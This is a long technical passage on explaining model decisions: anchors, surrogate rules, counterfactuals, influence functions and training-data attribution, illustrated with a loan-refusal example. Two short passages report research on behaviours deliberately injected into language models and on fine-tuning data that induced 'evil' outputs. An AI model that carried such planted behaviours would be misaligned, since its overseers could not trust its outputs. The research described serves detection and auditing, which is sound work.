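An anchor is an if-then rule for one case. When a file meets the rule's conditions, the model nearly always gives the same output, whatever the rest of the file contains. Ribeiro and colleagues published the method in 2018, after a 2016 forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters*. Two numbers describe an anchor:

Precision(*r*) = probability that f(*z*) = f(*x*), given that variant *z* satisfies rule *r*

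Coverage(*r*) = probability that a variant satisfies rule *r*

The search looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision, as *MAnchors* (2025) explains. The software estimates precision from samples, so it requires only a high probability that the rule is precise enough. For text, the required precision is usually at least 95%, according to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022).

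Suppose the lender refuses whenever the model's probability of refusal is above 0.50. Of the four mixtures that contain the late payments, the lender refuses two, so "two late payments" has a precision of 50%. The low income alone is no more precise. Together, the two facts have a precision of 100%, because the lender refuses with or without the house moves. Two of the eight mixtures contain both facts, so the coverage is 25%. The anchor is therefore "if there are two late payments and the income is 2,100 euros, refuse".

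*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives an example from health records in which the software found a one-condition anchor for a patient whom the model predicted would die. The anchor had a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22, so the rule is reliable where it applies but does not apply to the other 78% of cases.

Precision and coverage both depend on how the software generates variants. LIME deletes every occurrence of a selected word, whereas Anchors treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the official Anchors code generates variants differently from the original paper, and looks for the shortest rule because coverage can take a lot of computation. A precision of 95% therefore describes artificial texts, and doesn't mean that the lender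 refuses 95% of real applicants who meet the conditions.

### One set of rules for the whole model

A global surrogate can be a decision tree or a rule list. The analyst has to train it on the model's decisions, because a tree trained on whether borrowers repaid would be a second credit model and wouldn't explain the first. In a tree, each path from the first question to a final answer is a rule. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying such trees, reports a fidelity for each final answer, so a reader can see which rules imitate the model well.

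A single fidelity figure for the whole surrogate can hide a serious weakness. In this invented test, a rule list imitates a model on 1,000 applications:

| | Rule list approves | Rule list refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approved | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Model refused | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The rule list and the model agree on 920 of the 1,000 applications, so fidelity is 92%. But the rule list matches only 90 of the model's 150 refusals, or 60%. It would approve the other 60, so it gives no reason for those refusals, and refusals are the cases that need explaining. A surrogate that always approves would have a fidelity of 85% and explain nothing. Validators should therefore ask for fidelity on refusals separately, and compare overall fidelity with that of a surrogate that always gives the most common answer.

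More faithful surrogates also tend to be harder to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models. Its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms, compared with 0.959 and 42 terms for an analyst's surrogates. A doctor could hardly use a formula with 128 terms to explain a prediction to a patient.

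### Extracting rules from language models

A language model reads text, so an analyst must first decide which facts or concepts the rules can use. If an applicant's spelling affects the output of a lender's model but the analyst hasn't included spelling as a feature, no rule can use it, and the surrogate may attribute its effect to a feature correlated with spelling.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, avoided part of this difficulty by using simulated patients. In one experiment they described 20,000 of them by age, sex, race and creatinine, a blood marker, and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted a formula with the same structure as a standard clinical equation to each model's estimates. All else equal, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients and Claude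 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, compared with 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An older clinical equation included a 15.9% adjustment for Black patients, which medical bodies have since rejected. Overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis. These models are now old, but the method needs only queries and would work on newer ones.

The formula is better evidence of this average difference than of any single estimate. The mean estimates of GPT-4 and its surrogate were close, at 111.7 and 111.0, but GPT-4's answers clustered around particular values while the surrogate's were smooth. Han and colleagues present the smoothness as an advantage. It may make the surrogate a better predictor, but it also makes it less faithful to GPT-4, and so less useful for explaining why GPT-4 gave a particular number. In a separate experiment on heart disease, they tested the surrogates on real patients' outcomes,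 which measures the surrogates' accuracy rather than how well they imitate the language models.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from free text. The two language models it studies label prompts as harmful or harmless. For each prompt, another language model proposes concepts that support either label, such as "weapon request" or "video game context". LIME finds the words that influenced the label, and a further check discards concepts that those words don't support. The system, GloVE, then merges similar concepts across prompts into rules of the form "harmful if there is a weapon request, despite a video game context".

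Over seven datasets, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for one of the models and from 0.57 to 0.97 for the other. One comparison closely resembles our invented example. On a dataset called BeaverTails, GloVE and an older method both had a fidelity of 0.73 for the second model. Their F1 scores, which fall when rules miss cases of the target class or flag the wrong ones, were 0.70 and 0.16. (In our loan example, the rule list's F1 score on refusals is 0.69.)

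Gajcin et al. also asked 18 colleagues to use the rules to predict a model's labels. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those given the older method's rules were right 58% of the time. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. The study is small, but it suggests that people can struggle to apply rules even when the rules imitate the model fairly well.

Asking the language model for its rule would take much less effort. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared models' predictions on 20 tasks with the rules the models stated. In four tasks, the predictions largely matched the data but the stated rule implied a different boundary, so the rule was a poor surrogate for the model's behaviour. The predictions and the stated rule both matched the data in six tasks, and neither did in the other ten.

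### Why different surrogates can fit equally well

Suppose one rule list predicts refusal for applicants with two late payments and an income below 2,500 euros, and another predicts it for those with two late payments and a recent house move. If most of the lender's late payers with low incomes have also moved, the lists will make nearly the same predictions on past files. Both would predict refusal for our applicant, one because of her income and the other because of her moves. Two lists that each match the model on 920 of 1,000 applications can disagree with each other on up to 160 if their errors are on different applications.

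If past files don't show which list is better, the analyst can test both on invented applicants. Suppose an applicant has two late payments and a low income but has never moved. In our table the model refuses this person, with a probability of 0.80, and only the first list matches that decision. An applicant with late payments and recent moves who earns 3,500 euros gets 0.50, just low enough for approval, and again only the first list is right.

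Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, measured this problem by planting known rules in five language models. For example, whenever a model rated a topic as uncommon and fairly positive, a program added an instruction to write several paragraphs. Sovrano then tested whether two extraction methods, RuleFit and Sovrano's own RuleSHAP, could recover 14 such links between a condition and an effect on the text. Their top-ranked rules were almost equally good at identifying the affected topics, with median correlations of 0.75 and 0.76 with the truth. But RuleFit's top rule matched the planted one exactly in only 31% of cases, compared with 57% for RuleSHAP. Plain decision trees never recovered one exactly. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so a reader would depend heavily on the ranking.

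The same problem arises when the imitation is itself a language model. Researchers who can't inspect the inside of a commercial model often study an open one instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For the median pair, one model's confidence in its answers explained 72% of the variation in the other's (r² = 0.718), but the figure for the effect of deleting each sentence was only 45%. A lender that runs attribution on an open model to explain a hosted one could therefore give the wrong reasons for a decision even when both models reach it.

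### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a way to explain a model's decision without building a second model to imitate the first. A counterfactual explanation gives the variable values that led to a score, along with other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

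We can derive a counterfactual for our applicant from the rule "refuse if there are two late payments and the income is below 2,500 euros". The rule requires both conditions for a refusal, so the applicant would get the loan if either were false. The lender might then write, "If your income had been 2,500 euros, we would have approved your loan."

That sentence is true of the rule but may be false of the model. The model's probability of refusal is 0.80 at an income of 2,100 euros and 0.50 at 3,500. If it falls steadily in between, it is still about 0.71 at 2,500, and the lender would refuse her again. The lender could have caught the error by querying the model once with the changed income. Leonelli objects that someone who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging an approximation rather than the model. This criticism is fair for a counterfactual taken from a surrogate, unless the lender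 has checked it on the model itself.

Wachter and colleagues search the model directly. They look for a changed input *x*′ that minimises

λ · [f(*x*′) − *y*′]² + d(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the desired output and d measures the size of the change. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Their optimiser uses gradients, so someone who can only query a model has to search by trial and error.

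### Which change is the smallest?

Euros and late payments have no common unit, so the answer depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Adding up absolute changes also favours explanations that alter only a few features. The formula fails if more than half of the applicants have no late payments, because the MAD is then zero, so suppose the lender counts each late payment as one unit.

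Our applicant needs either 1,400 euros more income or no late payments. If the MAD of income is 800 euros, the income change has size 1.75 and removing two late payments has size 2, so the income change is smaller. If customers' incomes are more alike and the MAD is 600 euros, the income change has size 2.33, so removing the late payments is the smaller change. The explanation changes although the model and the applicant are the same.

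Wachter and colleagues found that scaling the distance had a large effect on counterfactuals for a model that predicted law students' grades. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, an unscaled distance gave a counterfactual with an impossible grade average of 8.4. A scaled distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

With text, the smallest change that reverses a decision may not alter any fact about the applicant. If replacing a comma reverses it, a developer should know, but the applicant learns nothing about her finances. Wachter and colleagues discuss a similar problem with images, where tiny changes that no camera would produce can alter a model's output. They conclude that a counterfactual must describe a world that is possible as well as close.

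### Can the applicant make the change?

A change may be possible in general but not for a particular applicant. Ours can't undo two late payments, though they may drop out of the period the lender considers. She might earn more by taking a job in another city, but she would also have to move house. The method ignores such links between variables because it changes some and holds the rest constant. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and an error in one field needn't affect the others.

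Whether a counterfactual must be feasible depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, in which she accepts the decision as correct and changes her circumstances, from contesting a decision she believes is wrong. A counterfactual that removes her past late payments is useless for recourse because she cannot undo them. But if the lender recorded someone else's late payments in her file, the same counterfactual shows her which entries to dispute.

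A lender could restrict the search to features that people can change, but this can hide discrimination. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race, which showed that the model's predictions depended on it. Holding race fixed would have removed that evidence. However, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

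### When there are many counterfactuals

Our applicant has two separate ways to get approved, but an applicant with a longer file can have far more. If a model approves an applicant once any five of ten facts improve, 252 equally small sets of changes would lead to approval. A search that starts from random points may return a different set each time it runs.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen for relevance as well as closeness. This makes it more likely that one is feasible, but 252 would be too many to use, so the lender still has to choose. It could truthfully send only the income counterfactual. The applicant might then never learn that the late payments also mattered, or check whether they were really hers.

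## How can an output be traced to training data?

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which changes the applicant's file but not the model, training-data attribution keeps the file the same and varies the training data. Suppose the lender fine-tuned its model on 5,000 old loan applications and wants to know which of them led the model to count house moves against the applicant.

### What would the model do without one example?

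The usual target is leave-one-out, as it was for features. The lender removes one old file, *z*, trains the model again and compares the two models' tendency to refuse the same applicant:

effect of removing *z* = f(*x*, θ(*D* without *z*)) − f(*x*, θ(*D*)).

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gold standard. Measuring it for every old file would take 5,000 training runs.

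A single comparison can also mislead, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Suppose removing a file changes the probability of refusal by 0.002, but two runs on identical data differ by 0.01. The lender can then learn almost nothing about the file's effect from one retraining, and would have to average over many runs with the file and many without it.

When two training files are nearly identical, removing only one has little effect on the model because the other remains. Overlapping features cause the same problem in feature attribution. Shapley values would account for this overlap, but *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that they require 2ⁿ training runs for *n* examples. The paper's open-source attribution library, like most of the field, instead estimates the effect of removing each example alone and adds up those effects for a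 group.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. It approximates the removal with a tiny change in how much that example counts in training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples. We give one example *z* a little extra weight ε:

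θ(ε) = arg min [ (1/*n*) Σᵢ L(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε · L(*z*, θ) ].

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/*n* the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇L(*z*ᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(*z*, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ̂).

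H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule then turns the movement of the weights into a change in the output:

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ̂).

This is the influence function as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it. Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimate for removal:

change in f ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ̂).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the training example, ∇L(*z*, θ̂), is the direction in which the model's loss on that example rises fastest. Removing the example pushes the weights in that direction. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts this push into a change in the weights. The weights barely move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, but the same push moves them much further in flat directions. The gradient of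 the query, ∇f(θ̂), measures how much the output we want to explain responds to that change. An unusual old file might shift the weights a lot and still have no influence on our applicant's refusal, because that decision doesn't depend on the weights that moved.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards around it in every direction. Neither assumption usually holds for a large network, so for a language model the formula is an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested.

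### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for everyone. It is trained on five labels, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means a refusal. With the loss ½(θ − *y*)² for each label *y*, the best weight is the mean of the labels, 0.6.

We want to know what happens if we remove one of the 1s. The gradient of that example is θ − *y* = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is 1 too. The formula gives

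(1/5) · 1 · 1 · (−0.4) = −0.08.

The remaining labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, whose mean is 0.5. The true change is therefore −0.10.

The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all five examples, and removing one takes away a fifth of it. Dividing −0.08 by the remaining 0.8 gives exactly −0.10. With 5,000 labels, the same error would be 0.02%.

Removing a group makes the error larger. If we remove two of the 1s, the individual estimates add up to a change of −0.16, but the mean actually changes by −0.27, to 0.33. The error in this model depends on the share of the data that we remove, so removing 50 files out of 5,000 would cause an error of only 1%. Language models have other sources of error that matter far more.

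### Fitting the formula to a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues avoided computing the full matrix by using EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian that made influence functions usable on large language models.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) explains that it approximates a layer's curvature from two covariance matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 10¹² entries, whereas the two covariance matrices have a million each. EK-FAC also corrects the size of the approximate curvature in each direction.

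The gradients also take up a lot of storage. Each training example has a gradient with one number per weight, so with 5,000 files and a billion weights, the gradients would fill ten terabytes at two bytes per number. TRAK and LoGra shorten each gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which the scores depend on.

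Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *dattri-LLM* that TRAK projects the whole gradient at once, while LoGra projects two factors of it separately. These factors are the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, whose product is the layer's gradient. If each factor shrinks from 1,000 numbers to 64, the layer's gradient shrinks from a million numbers to 4,096. Liu and colleagues ran such calculations on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors, though on only 512 training sequences per run. Their benchmark measured speed, so it shows that the calculations can run on large models but not whether the scores are right.

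A lender that fine-tuned its model with low-rank adaptation can trace an output more easily, because it needs gradients only for the small set of added weights. Quirke and colleagues say this cuts the storage per example by orders of magnitude.

### Following the training run

TracIn, a method from 2020, doesn't use the Hessian. It relies on checkpoints, copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. When training takes a step on an example, it moves the weights against that example's gradient. If the query's gradient points in the same direction, the step also lowers the loss on the query. TracIn adds this up over the checkpoints:

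TracIn(*z*) = Σₜ ηₜ · ∇L(*z*, θₜ) · ∇L(query, θₜ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step at time *t*.

This sum ignores what later training does to the effect. Unrolling methods follow it to the end of the run. For plain gradient descent, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the change in the query's loss from leaving *z* out of step *s* as approximately

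η_s · ∇L(query, θ_T)ᵀ · [ Πₜ (I − ηₜ Hₜ) ] · ∇L(*z*, θ_s),

where θ_T are the final weights and the product runs over all the steps after *s*. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the original change. In our five-label model the curvature is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step keeps 90% of the change. After 20 more steps, 12% of it is left. An old loan file that the model saw once, early in training, can therefore matter much less than the same file seen near the end.

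SOURCE reduces the computation needed by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature of the loss as constant within each. MAGIC differentiates through the entire run. Both methods need information recorded during training, but developers who publish a model often release only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, outsiders can therefore trace only the effects of their own fine-tuning.

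### Similar text and cited documents

A much simpler approach is to search the training text for the words in the output. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, does this for the OLMo models, whose training text of trillions of tokens is public. It finds training passages that match parts of an answer word for word.

A match between an output and a training passage shows that the model could have learned the words from that passage, but not that the answer would have been different without it. If a thousand documents contain the sentence "frequent moves suggest financial instability", deleting the matched one from the training data will hardly change the answer.

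Training text can also affect a model without resembling its output. Chen and colleagues looked for the samples that most influenced induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Many of the top samples were repetitive computer markup, which a search for words matching the output would not have found. In models with 14 to 160 million weights, deleting high-influence samples (at most 10% of the total) slowed the development of induction heads, and repeating those samples sped it up. Deleting or repeating random samples had no such effect. The induction heads still ended up about equally strong, so the high-influence samples mostly affected how soon the ability appeared.

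Berdoz and colleagues compared word matching with gradient methods. They took the examples that each method ranked highest, trained the model on them for one more step and measured how much the probability of a generated text changed. Their own method, DABGO, starts from the generated text instead. It trains one copy of the model slightly towards that text and another slightly away from it, then ranks training examples by how much the two copies differ on them.

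| Average change in probability from the 20 top-ranked examples | Model trained on Wikipedia | Model trained on old books |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 9% | 43% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 68% | 104% |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 10% | 61% |
| DABGO | 77% | 471% |

Word matching did nearly as well as DABGO on factual sentences and beat it when each method picked only one example. Word matching did much worse on the books, where the model had learned an author's style. A tendency to refuse people who move often is probably closer to a style than to a fact, since the model may have learned it from many files that share few words. The test measures the effect of training on an example again, but the lender wants to know the effect of never having trained on it. Berdoz and colleagues checked their result by retraining without the top-ranked examples, but for only four texts.

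Some systems retrieve documents before answering, add them to the prompt and cite them. If the lender's system retrieves a page of its credit policy, that page is part of the input *x*, so feature attribution can be used to estimate its effect on the decision. The citation can't show which training data led the model to treat house moves as a bad sign.

### Testing the scores by retraining

Since nobody can check every score by leaving out one example at a time, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train new models on each subset. For every subset they also add up the attribution scores of the examples in it, which gives a prediction of the output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs:

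LDS = rank correlation, over subsets *S*, between Σ_{*i* in *S*} τᵢ and F(*S*),

where τᵢ is the score of example *i* and F(*S*) is the average output of the models trained on *S*. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. In *LoRIF* (2026), the test took 100 subsets with five small GPT-2 models trained on each, or 500 training runs.

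The LDS depends on the order of the predicted changes, not their size. In our five-label model, removing a 1 changes the output by −0.10 and removing a 0 changes it by +0.15, while the formula gives −0.08 and +0.12. Every estimate is 20% too small, but the order is correct, so the LDS is 1. A method with a high LDS can help a lender decide which files to inspect first, but the score alone wouldn't justify a claim that one batch raised the applicant's probability of refusal by six percentage points.

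Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. They retrained it 400 times.

| Method | What it uses besides the training data | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

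MAGIC's result is encouraging because it means that someone who controls the training run can predict the data's effect on an output almost perfectly. EK-FAC and TrackStar, the methods that scale most easily to big models and large numbers of queries, have low scores. Their rankings contain some information but also many errors.

Some of the shortfall could come from the test. Random variation between training runs lowers the measured correlation, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out:

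measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*).

Here λ is the variance due to random training choices divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and *R* is the number of training runs per subset. Vary and colleagues found λ = 3.43 for an image model, so even with five runs per subset the measured correlation is 23% too low. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, which makes the correlation only 4% too low with five runs and 15% too low with one. That is too little noise to explain EK-FAC's low score of 0.257. Estimating the noise and correcting for it also let them match the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

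Adding up scores also leaves out joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models can respond differently to combinations of training examples even when each example has the same individual score in both, and a test of the sums can't distinguish them. This matters for the lender if the model learned to count house moves against applicants only because two groups of files reinforced each other.

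The LDS is also limited in disputes about a specific decision, because it concerns the average behaviour of models trained in a certain way, whereas the lender used one particular model to refuse our applicant. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the field needs tests for individual trained models as well.

### Errors that better records can reduce

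Deng and colleagues ran one such test by leaving an example out of a single training step, keeping the rest of the run the same, and comparing the true change with the estimate. They divided the errors into those from a mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure, those from the formula's approximations, and small ones from computational effects such as rounding.

The largest mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which carries momentum over from earlier steps and scales each weight's step separately. When Deng and colleagues rewrote the formula for AdamW, the rank correlation between predicted and true changes rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tested. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned to follow instructions,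 it rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

The correlation for Llama was only 0.28 at a learning rate twelve times higher, even with the right optimiser. Bigger steps make the formula's straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. The learning rate that trains the model best may therefore be too high for tracing its outputs well.

To use these methods, a lender needs records of the optimiser settings, the learning rate at each step and the order of the examples, and preferably the checkpoints too. A bank that kept only the final model no longer has the information that the most accurate methods need.

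### When methods pick different examples

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods fell into four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as judged by a separate model, or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which document in a random pair another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on similarity of meaning.

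The methods disagree so much that the choice of method can determine which old files are blamed for an output. Even if they agreed, they could all be wrong. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. In a loan dispute, each side's expert could do this without falsifying anything.

The top-ranked examples can also be puzzling. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on small GPT-2-type models by retraining the models on controlled splits of the data. The examples ranked as influential were relevant on average, but some lacked the linguistic feature or fact in question. A reviewer who finds no house moves in the top ten files therefore can't conclude from this that the method has failed.

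Kowal and colleagues address a related complaint, that influence functions often return examples that share little with the query except wording. They replace the gradient of one output with the gradient of a concept, which they represent as a direction in the model's internal numbers. The lender would look for a direction in the loan model that tracks unstable housing, then identify the old files that strengthened it.

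They tested this by fine-tuning models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the models and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Removing the examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting, and the concept version did best on all four datasets for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The concept version took as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A rough approximation that only compares each example with the concept's direction took 57 seconds and did about as well in many settings. But half of each dataset was deliberately bad, and a lender looking for 50 misleading files among 5,000 has a harder problem. The lender would also have to show that its direction tracks housing rather than,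 say, low income.

### What a lender or hospital can find out

Tracing an output to groups of training examples is more promising than tracing it to single ones. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find which tokens contributed most to a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that ranked highest raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

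This is suited to checking whether a batch of fine-tuning files had the wrong labels. The lender can calculate scores for several refused applicants who had moved often, add up the scores by batch and have someone read the files in the highest-scoring batches. This check is needed because a correctly labelled file can be just as influential as a mislabelled one. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 examples, and several methods located the flipped labels better than chance, but the tests used small image models.

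Before acting on the scores, the lender should retrain without the suspect batch. If it has only 20 batches, it could skip the scores and leave out each batch in turn. Three runs on each version of the data, including the full set, would take 63 fine-tuning runs, which may well be practical for a small model with low-rank adaptation. This would measure the effect of each batch, and the spread between runs would show how reliable the measurement is.

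Tracing a memorised record can take both a text search and retraining. If a hospital's model writes out details that seem to belong to a real patient, the quickest way to find the source is to search the fine-tuning data for the same words. A match doesn't show that deleting that note would solve the problem, because the model may have learned the details from several notes. In that case, the hospital would have to remove all of them, retrain the model and try to draw out the details again.

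### Why outsiders usually can't run these methods

An applicant can't do any of this, and neither can an auditor who can only query the model, because it requires the model's weights and training data. A published summary of the data wouldn't help, since the formula uses the gradient of each individual training example.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could trace a hidden model's outputs to its training data by using a proxy model. They trained proxies on the same data, calculated TRAK scores on them and measured the LDS against the hidden model. When the hidden model was GPT-2, a proxy of the same design scored 0.169, a smaller relative called DistilGPT2 scored 0.165, and a related model with 3% as many weights scored 0.104. Design mattered more than size. For an image model, a proxy of the same design scored 0.324, while a larger network with a different layout scored 0.099.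 Training the proxies to copy the hidden model's outputs made little difference, so being able to query a closed model helps little if its design is unknown.

Scores calculated on GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly better than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model. This is convenient for outsiders who lack computing power, but it is also a reason to be cautious about all these figures. It suggests that the scores largely reflect general relationships between texts and may reveal little about what is specific to the model that made the decision.

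In all of these experiments the outsider had the complete training data, which is rarely true of a commercial model. Without the data, an outsider has no records to score and can only use membership inference, a family of tests that estimate whether a model learned from a particular record. A patient who holds a copy of her own record could have it tested this way, but she couldn't find out which other people's records shaped an answer about her. Auditors depend on the developer to run the attribution analysis unless the law or a contract gives them access to the weights and the data.

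A lender that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service has its own 5,000 files but not the model's weights, so it can't calculate gradients. It can still pay the provider to fine-tune the model again without a suspect batch, then compare the two versions' decisions. If the model still refuses applicants who move often after the lender has removed every file that could have caused this, the pattern may come from the pretraining text, which only the provider can search.

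## Do explanations match what the model did?

Nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. Researchers predict what a change would do if the explanation were right, then make the change and check the result. A developer can test a claim about training data by retraining the model without the suspect files. To test feature attribution, a developer can remove the highest-scoring facts from the input and run the model again, but removing a fact from a text is less clear-cut than leaving a file out of training.

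### Removing the top-scored words, or keeping only those

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the output moves. A sufficiency test keeps only those parts and measures how much of the original output survives. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, define the surviving share as

retention = [ s(kept parts) − s(empty input) ] / [ s(full input) − s(empty input) ],

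where s is the model's score for its original answer. A retention of 1 means that the kept parts are enough to reproduce the answer.

We can run both tests on the loan case, where the model's probability of refusal is 0.80 for the applicant and 0.20 for the reference applicant, who takes the place of the empty input. Suppose three explanations each name a different pair of facts as the most important:

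| Facts named | Fall in refusal probability when we replace them | Retention when we keep only them |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and income | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Late payments and house moves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income and house moves | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Both tests support the late payments and the income as the explanation, as the Shapley values did. The tests can give different results when facts overlap, as in the file with two warnings that were each enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only one of those warnings is correct but incomplete. It passes the sufficiency test but fails the deletion test.

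A test can also favour methods that resemble it. Leave-one-out gives its top score to the part whose removal changes the output most, so it will always score best on a deletion test that removes one part, and a validator learns almost nothing new from that result.

### Texts unlike anything the model normally sees

In the loan table we swapped facts between two applicants, so the model always received a complete application. Most tests on text delete words instead. If a sufficiency test keeps a fifth of the words, the model might receive "late two 2,100 moved", which is unlike anything in its training data. Its output can then change just because the text is broken. As a result, a poor explanation may score well on a deletion test, and a good one may score badly on a sufficiency test.

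Basu and Chakraborty deal with this by comparing each explanation with random ones. They keep only the top-scored 20% of words, measure the retention, and do the same for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention, and an uninformative explanation should get about 50%. In their illustration, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50, so the retention is 0.79. This is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

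They also ran a version that fills the gaps with text from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the answer. The input then has a normal length and mostly normal phrases, though it may not make sense as a whole. For the film phrase, the win rate falls from 92% to 44%. The gap can go either way, as these win rates for attention scores show:

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
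|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

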